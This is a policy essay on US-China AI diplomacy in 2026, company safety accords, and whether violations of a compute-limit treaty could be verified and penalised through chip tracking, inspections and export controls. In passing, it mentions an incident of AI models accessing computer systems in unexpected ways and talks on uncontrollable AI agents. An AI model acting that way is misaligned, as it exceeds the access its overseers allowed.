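Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first session.

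Both governments published the results of Xi's visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. In each, the countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", schedule the next exchange for November, and agree to set up a communication channel for incidents.

The main difference is in the name. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. China's text has "AI" throughout. Its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

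Neither text sets any limits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that the governments have not made clear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

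Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the work. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

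On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue's scope in more detail, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He said the talks should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he had earlier mentioned responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as possible topics. In all these areas, each country gains if the other is more careful and neither has to fall behind, so progress would be weak evidence that either is willing to slow down.

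Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit of 18 and 19 November. In its summary, China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Two further results are known only from American officials' remarks after the meeting. On 20 November Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It extends a 2024 understanding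 between Xi and President Biden that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A commander might satisfy both understandings by approving a machine's recommendation within seconds.

Trump announced the second result the same day, saying that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The remark still matters because Trump had argued until then that regulation would help China win.

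Presidents Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The summit was an unpromising setting for a wider agreement. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that Washington had stripped down the agenda. The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### What each government wants

Before the September summit, Trump asked American companies not to slow down and said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added that China took the same position (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). After the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, the day before he announced joint guardrails, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle the technology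 (WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026)).

Xi sounds more cautious. In Shenzhen he called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. But a government can support human control and still build more capable systems as fast as it can, so Xi's call doesn't commit China to slowing down.

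When American AI executives called for restraint in September, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called the warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Each side treated restraint as a trick by the other, which suggests that neither trusted its rival nearly enough for restraint to work in an assurance game.

Both governments have also made sacrifices to compete. On 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. The restriction took business from American chip companies and risked Chinese retaliation. Bessent told an interviewer that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was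 probably many years behind. He also called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Pessimists can reasonably treat this as their best evidence, since actions that require sacrifice are harder to fake than speeches, but it does not quite prove their case. A state that would prefer to stop if its rival did would still protect its lead in the meantime, because being left behind is the worst outcome in both games. The chip rules show that Washington does not expect China to hold back, but not what Washington would do if China did.

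American public opinion could still change the incentives for restraint. Trump announced the guardrails after midterm elections in which voters from both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres, and during a series of technology outages that had led him to replace his cyber director. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If more voters come to fear AI, a president might see restraint as a political benefit at home rather than a concession to China. Xi faces less direct electoral pressure, so the same shift in public opinion might affect the two governments to different degrees.

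### The UN, the summits and China's proposal

Bodies with wider membership have produced advice and declarations, but none can order a state to act. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reports every year on published research about the opportunities and risks of AI, but it may not prescribe policy or cover military uses. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The dialogue lets governments and others compare approaches but cannot adopt binding rules. The assembly scheduled it for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

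The panel could still give governments a shared estimate of the danger from AI, which the optimists need. The ozone assessments gave governments such an estimate before they negotiated limits. It might persuade both leading states that a disaster is likely enough for restraint to be in their own interest, though it would have less influence in Washington if the American government continued to reject the panel.

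China has proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. According to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, Xi promoted it at the 2025 APEC summit as a way to set governance rules and make AI a "public good", and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. The proposal is at least partly a bid for influence, especially over poorer countries that want access to AI. An organisation built around access would help with the side payments in an eventual treaty, but it would have no obvious way to limit what China or the United States developed.

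The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration acknowledging the risk of catastrophic harm. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. That is the closest the summits have come to a commitment to restraint, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 summit in Paris, which put more emphasis on investment than on danger. The 2026 summit in New Delhi also produced only voluntary commitments.

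International bodies with more member states seem to require less of them. This may not matter much for a first agreement on frontier AI, since two countries do most of the development, but it would matter later if other countries approached the frontier without having agreed to anything.

### The companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the most detailed company position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. He argued that regulation would require the United States and China to cooperate, but also that other countries should actively prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. That aim makes cooperation harder, because China would have to help slow AI development while other countries tried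 to keep it from leading.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*, reported that Altman, OpenAI's head, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, while Musk posted "Dario is right". So the companies were willing to accept more scrutiny without waiting for a treaty. They made slowing down conditional on what others did, as players in an assurance game would, but a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down might say the same.

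Companies with a less cautious reputation have also raised concerns. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the MAIM strategy, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence and urging researchers to leave the "default path". In the passages that VOA quotes, he did not commit Meta to a slower pace.

In late September, Trump and six companies signed a White House accord that he called morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) summarises the commitments as internal controls to monitor what AI systems can do, teams to run them, independent external auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. On 3 December the companies and the government set dates for carrying out the commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

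| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place and aim for an independent board committee to review compliance |

The controls are supposed to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, a response to the kind of incident that alarmed the public over the summer. None of these commitments caps a training run, delays a release or sets a penalty. An auditor could report that a company had followed its own standards even if those standards were weak. The accord may still help prepare for a treaty if the audits give the government reliable information about the companies.

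These companies only partly resemble an industry that gains from regulation, as DuPont did once it expected to sell substitutes for CFCs. The largest AI companies could gain from costly safety rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford. If audits and tests cost $50 million a year, they take 0.5 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but half at one that earns $100 million. A rule that slowed every company equally would also keep the leaders ahead.

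AI companies have a commercial interest in some kinds of regulation, but so far not in a cap on capability, the kind that would stop a race. A company that gives up its next model has no substitute for it and can sell only its current models, while competitors work to match them. Its investors have also paid for data centres in the expectation of more capable systems. Companies do have a legitimate reason to ask governments to act first, since competitors that agreed among themselves to hold back products could face antitrust claims.

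Their warnings may still be sincere. A company can support a rule because it fears a disaster, because it fears a competitor, or both. If the rule is good, a government doesn't need to know which motive is stronger, but it does need to know whether the company will still support the rule once it begins to cost money.

### Signs that the game has changed

A step that required a sacrifice from one side would be better evidence than another statement, but the sacrifice alone would not be enough, because a state that intended to cheat would gain more from being trusted than one that honestly wanted mutual restraint. In the two-state example, mutual racing gives each state 2, mutual restraint gives each 3, and a state that races while its rival holds back gets 4. To persuade its rival to hold back, a state that intended to cheat would therefore give up as much as 2, while an honest state would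 give up no more than 1.

The most convincing steps do little harm to a state that keeps its word and much more to one that breaks it. Suppose a state lets foreign inspectors into its largest data centres. If it restrains itself, the inconvenience of the visits lowers the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 2.8. If it tries to race, the inspectors raise the alarm and the other side responds, which lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 1.5. Once the inspectors are in, the state does better to keep its promise as long as its rival does, and its rival can work that out.

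An American president could take such a step by offering China a way to confirm that the largest US training runs had stayed below an agreed size, on condition that China reciprocated within a few months. China could take one by opening its largest clusters to observation before Washington relaxed any chip controls. In either case, the government would reveal something it now treats as a strategic secret. A company could take a smaller step by giving its embedded evaluators the power to delay a profitable release, then accepting a delay that its competitors did not share.

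Smaller signs that the two governments want restraint could come sooner. They could put their understanding on military decisions in writing and define what counts as a major operation. Both could require their companies to report serious incidents, as Triolo suggests, and then use the new channel to disclose an embarrassing failure of their own before the other side discovered it. A government would have little reason to do that if it thought every admission helped its rival.

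## Could violations be detected?

Inspectors at a rival state's largest data centres could detect a prohibited training run there, but not one at a site they didn't know about. Advocates of verification think outsiders could also find hidden sites, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity. Critics reply that a finished model is a file anyone can copy, and that better software keeps reducing the hardware needed to train new models.

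The two sides are partly discussing different activities. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on chips because they are physical and so easier to control than data or algorithms. That is a good reason to expect that inspectors could monitor large training runs, but a much weaker reason to expect that they could monitor what people do with models that already exist.

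### Four things to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. A verifier has to confirm that developers used their chips as they declared, that those uses comply with the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. A state that wants to cheat will look for the task the verifier does worst. If the chance of detection is 95 per cent for three of the tasks and 30 per cent for hidden clusters, a well-informed cheat will hide a cluster, and the chance of catching it is about 30 per cent.

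The proposed scheme has six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to cover all four verification tasks, so a violator would have to defeat every layer. If three layers each missed half of all violations and failed independently, together they would miss one in eight. But the layers may not fail independently, since a small and closely watched team would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. The scheme covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, but not projects that are much smaller.

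The readiness estimates below come mostly from Harack and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The estimates assume that governments put serious effort into the work.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owners and locations of declared chips | Smuggled chips and old ones that nobody declares | Size and location of clusters | Under a year |
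| Data-centre inspections | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Undeclared sites, and what the chips compute | Layout and equipment | Feasible now |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Small or disguised sites | Customers' electricity use | In use now |
| On-chip security features | The code and data a chip has run | Chips that lack the features, and hacked ones | Models and code, if the security fails | Partly available; at least two years for secure location checks |
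| Network taps and sensors | Work that does not match a declaration | Uses small enough to fit within the margin of error | Data traffic, if someone rigs the device | Several months to three years |
| Repeating parts of a training run | False declarations | Runs that nobody declared | Models, data and code | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any kind of violation | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the staff know | Available now |

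### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors would count a random sample of the registered chips and install cameras to show whether anyone moved them. Chips could also help prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make a different chip answer instead. Scher and Thiergart think a major government could probably extract the key from existing chips.

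Verifiers who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are computing. To check a declared training run, they could choose random segments of it, repeat them on trusted hardware and compare the results. If a developer had faked 5 per cent of the segments, repeating 20 random segments would give a 64 per cent chance of finding a fake, and repeating 60 would give a 95 per cent chance. A developer might still forge records that pass the comparison, and researchers are working on tests for such forgeries.

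Repeating a run also cannot show that the data centre did nothing else. To show that, the verifier has to account for all the chips' time, perhaps by estimating the total from power meters. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and the declared work accounts for all but 300,000. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the missing 4 per cent is enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A small percentage error can hide a serious violation, as it can at a large plutonium plant.

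These checks involve an AI company's most valuable secrets, including its code and its models' weights (the numbers that training produces). Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard. The developer's equipment would first produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that matches only the original training records and doesn't reveal their contents. The developer would then load the records into the neutral data centre, whose computers would check that they match the commitment, test them against the rules and release only the result. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

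This works only if both countries trust the hardware. Some AI chips already have the necessary feature, called confidential computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and its competitor AMD's versions of this and related technology. Engineers usually cannot fix a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

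Separate devices avoid much of this problem, because technicians can attach them to existing chips and both sides can vet a simple design. Harack and colleagues think the devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused effort. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years to develop a secure add-on processor and another year to produce and install it. The slower estimate looks safer, because *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) still proposed a schematic design for network taps.

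Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that, even with all the methods combined, states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected the same effort to allow only limited verification. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November on human control of military operations is therefore in one of the hardest areas to verify.

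### Finding hidden chips

Finding undeclared clusters is the hardest of the four tasks, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that the difficulty grows quickly as the clusters get smaller. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. When Joshua Clymer tested an automatic classifier on satellite images, it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones.

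Power records have similar limits. A constant load of 10 megawatts could come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine instead of an AI data center, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 AI chips.

How much this matters depends on the limit inspectors have to enforce. The hard limits in the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach these limits if each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, an optimistic rate.

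| Hidden chips (in H100s) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Satellites are useful for enforcing high compute limits but nearly useless for enforcing low ones. To exceed 10^27 FLOP within a year, a state would need a site far larger than the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. It could exceed 10^25 FLOP in four months with 1,000 chips in a building that looks like many others.

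Even large sites might go undetected if a state deliberately hid them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) investigates whether states could hide such clusters under the sea. Baker and colleagues point out that a state might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres, whose employees could then report the project.

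Tracking AI chips is probably easier than searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each new one at the factory and track it to its data centre. Chips already in circulation are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Tracking every new chip would keep that number from growing.

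People who work on a project could also report violations. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94 per cent. With a team of 20, it falls to 18 per cent. A government that planned to cheat would choose a small and loyal team, and such a team could be enough if AI automated research. Foreign intelligence services might still notice the project, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such services.

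### How better software erodes a limit

Better algorithms make a fixed compute limit less effective because developers can get the same results with less compute. This is why MIRI's draft would ban research on such algorithms. At the threefold yearly improvement the draft cites, developers could match a training run of 10^25 FLOP with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and about 1.1 × 10^24 after two.

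*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 10^25 FLOP and cites a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues as evidence that any fixed limit will become outdated. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months implies a yearly gain between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. Anthropic's Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the yearly gain had reached about fourfold.

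| Yearly improvement | Equivalent of 10^25 FLOP after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 |

After three years, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 25. The rate of progress is hard to measure because successive models differ in size, data and method, and researchers have to decide how much of the improvement to credit to each. Estimates based on how well models predict text can also miss gains from later stages of training. But some methods save more in large runs than in small ones, so a hidden cluster might benefit less than the average suggests. A treaty could also slow progress, since researchers need many chips to test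 new methods.

Even under the middle estimate, the limit would become less effective within a few years. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the same capability would take 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which the cluster could complete in about four months without exceeding the limit.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute. This would restore the protection in principle but make violations harder to detect. If the limit fell from 10^25 to 10^23, the 100 chips in a container could exceed it in 12 days.

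The critics are therefore right that hardware limits will not last indefinitely. Baker and colleagues accept this, and see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. A limit that lasts several years could still be useful, depending on what governments do in that time.

### Copied models and scattered training

A limit on training does not restrict the use of models that already exist. A state could obey the limit and still plan cyberattacks with a stolen or downloaded model. It could also adapt the model with a little further training, or get better answers by letting it run longer on each question. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers only unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use to later research.

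To monitor how people use a model, a verifier would have to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart's most promising suggestion is to keep the weights inside a closely guarded data centre, but this would not help with models that developers have already published. Very large-scale use is easier to monitor, because serving millions of people takes thousands of chips and the methods for checking training apply there too. For smaller-scale use, Baker and colleagues think only the on-chip features and the network taps might work.

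Distributed training, in which several data centres share one training run, makes searching for hidden buildings less effective. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would be as inconspicuous as ten supermarkets, but together they could do up to as much work as a single 10,000-chip cluster. Slow connections between sites reduce efficiency because the chips have to keep exchanging updates. To keep their conclusions cautious, Harack and colleagues assume this loss will be minimal, but they don't try to prove it.

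Because training across groups of chips requires these exchanges, Scher and Thiergart propose restricting them. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips keep its fast internal connections but give it only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for efficient training with other groups. This could work for declared chips but not hidden ones. Tracking chips from the factory would remain useful however widely a state scattered them, and extra sites would need extra staff, any of whom might reveal the hidden chips.

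### What the other regimes observe

The four precedents depend on very different kinds of evidence.

| Regime | What it observes | Known or likely blind spot | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Gases in the air | Illegal CFC-11 production went unnoticed for about six years | None |
| Nuclear arms control | Warheads, missiles and nuclear material | Undeclared sites, as in Iraq | Chips and data centres |
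| Global minimum tax | Company accounts | Profits left out of the accounts | Records of chip use |
| WTO | Published trade rules | Secret measures | National AI laws |

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent, because inspectors for an AI agreement would also have to account for specialised physical items at declared sites and look for undeclared ones. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. He concludes that the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI training could become no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Governments would first need secure and affordable ways to inspect chips, and a modest inspection system they could expand quickly.

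The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker in two respects. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, so inspectors can keep looking for the same quantity, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year. Swabs can also reveal secret enrichment, but a missing AI chip looks much like any other computer part. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares nuclear and AI verification tool by tool, which is more useful than asking whether AI as a whole resembles nuclear technology.

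### A test that would settle the dispute

Governments could resolve much of this disagreement by experiment. One team, with the money and skills of an intelligence service, would hide clusters of various sizes and try to complete a training run above an agreed limit. Another team would search for them with only the access a treaty would allow. Some trials would include no violation, so that the organisers could count false alarms. A third team would try to steal secrets through the verification equipment. The searchers would have to raise the alarm before a run finished, because a violator could copy the model afterwards.

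Nobody has yet produced evidence of this quality. Clymer's sample included only four sites below 10 megawatts, and Baker and colleagues note that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices in their scheme. A convincing test would also need a fair number of trials. If the searchers found the cluster in all 10 trials, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident only that the true detection rate was above 74 per cent. With 30 out of 30, that figure would rise to 90 per cent.

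Critics would have to accept that a limit of 10^25 FLOP was enforceable for now if searchers could reliably find 1,000 chips scattered over several sites. But if searchers often missed clusters of 100,000 chips, advocates would have to accept that even a limit of 10^27 FLOP depended on trust. A result between the two seems more likely on present evidence, and negotiators could use it to judge how low a limit they could enforce.

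## Could holdouts and violators be made to pay?

Catching a violator makes little difference unless other states then penalize it. Supporters of an AI agreement think they could do so by cutting off advanced chips, because frontier AI depends on them and a few allied countries control the factories and machines that make them. Skeptics doubt that losing access to chips would outweigh the benefits of leading in AI, or that governments would use such a penalty against a great power. If no peaceful penalty is strong enough, the remaining option is the kind of sabotage that states would threaten under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

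### What the statistics on treaties show

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) provide the broadest statistical evidence in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Only 82 reported results in enough detail to combine, giving 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

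Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. In those five areas, enforcement was the only design feature associated with success. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference, which gives some reason to doubt that verification alone would make an AI treaty effective.

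In an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier said that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. One plausible reason is that a government that breaks a trade agreement puts its own exporters at risk, even if no court can punish it. Agreements negotiated by smaller groups also seemed to do better.

These findings are better at showing whether a treaty had a detectable effect than how large the effect was. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each estimate to a Z-statistic, which divides the estimated effect by its standard error. A 2 per cent improvement with a standard error of 0.5 gives a Z of 4, while a 20 per cent improvement with a standard error of 10 gives a Z of only 2. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may lack rigorous studies. An average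 can also hide an individual success such as the Montreal Protocol.

Results can also depend on the method. Hoffman and colleagues reported that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a separate statistical study, cites earlier work that found the convention had a weak beneficial effect on measles vaccination, and notes that some governments ratify human rights treaties with no intention of keeping them.

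The most serious problem for the enforcement finding is that governments choose which treaties to sign and what to put in them. Suppose there are 20 treaties on easy subjects and 20 on hard ones, and that 80 per cent of the easy treaties and 20 per cent of the hard ones succeed, with or without enforcement. If governments accept enforcement in 15 of the easy treaties but only 5 of the hard ones, 65 per cent of treaties with enforcement will succeed, compared with 35 per cent of those without it, even though enforcement has no effect.

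| | Easy treaties that succeed | Hard treaties that succeed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With enforcement | 12 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 65% |
| Without enforcement | 4 of 5 | 3 of 15 | 35% |

Enforcement appears to nearly double the success rate even though it has no effect. Enforcement could also appear less effective than it is if governments insisted on it where they most expected cheating.

Political scientists debated this problem well before 2022. Jana von Stein argued that treaties mainly screen states, attracting those that would have complied anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and that selection explained little of the gap between von Stein's results and earlier, more favourable ones. They were debating particular estimates, so the exchange can't show how much selection affects a review of 53 treaties.

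The team also found that treaties had their largest measured effects at signing, much smaller effects at ratification and none at entry into force, as Steven Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that enforcement works through punishment, because a treaty's court or committee can't normally punish anyone until the treaty is in force. Governments may change their behaviour early because they expect enforcement later, or they may accept enforcement only in treaties they already take seriously.

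Utrecht University's more recent *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* summarises a commentary in *Nature*, written after talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025. It describes a pattern of many meetings and decisions with very little effect. The assessment does not test enforcement.

The statistics are a reason to put a penalty in an AI treaty, but they provide little evidence about whether it would work on China or the United States. The review excluded treaties between two countries, such as New START, and a first agreement on frontier AI might well have only two parties. It also measured whether a treaty provided for enforcement, not whether anyone would enforce it against a great power.

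### Access to chips in exchange for compliance

Chips are the obvious thing to deny holdouts and violators. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their circuits. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain supply other important inputs.

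*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares this with nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The ban could also be narrow, because the most advanced AI chips make up only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

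Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to go with an international AI agency. The agency would check whether each state regulated frontier AI adequately, and members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that passed. A state that failed could regain access by correcting the problem. Belfield sets out four steps:

1. Manufacturers give each chip an identity and record its owner in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies.
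2. Every seller becomes responsible for where its chips go next, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features. One version would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving a signed digital permit, so members could switch off a diverted batch.
4. Members withhold chips from states outside the scheme.

Belfield argues that chips suit this purpose because they are hard to stockpile. If the members' computing capacity doubled every year while a holdout's stayed the same, a holdout that started with equal capacity would have an eighth as much as the members after three years. Unlike a fine, the penalty grows with time, but it does little in the first few months. A state close to a decisive breakthrough might achieve it with the chips it already had.

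Under O'Keefe's plan, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would review one another. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

Both plans make a safety agreement more like a trade agreement, in which each member has a continuing benefit to lose. They are most convincing for countries that buy chips and have no prospect of making them. Belfield expects that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions but would have an interest in keeping their access to chips. O'Keefe concedes that his plan assumes private companies will do most AI development, and that governments may be lenient with national champions or their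 own military projects.

### The record of American export controls

The United States has already tried withholding chips from China, and has changed its policy several times.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Restricts sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| January 2025 | Publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would control chip exports to most of the world |
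| May 2025 | Abandons that rule before most of it takes effect |
| 2025 | President Trump approves sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies, and exports to five more countries |

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a worldwide system of access. It divided countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The US government dropped the rule when other countries had barely begun to adjust to it.

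Chinese companies found ways around the controls run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the 2023 rule did not expressly state whether it covered renting computing power, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. Data centres there could sell computing time to companies that were not allowed to buy the chips.

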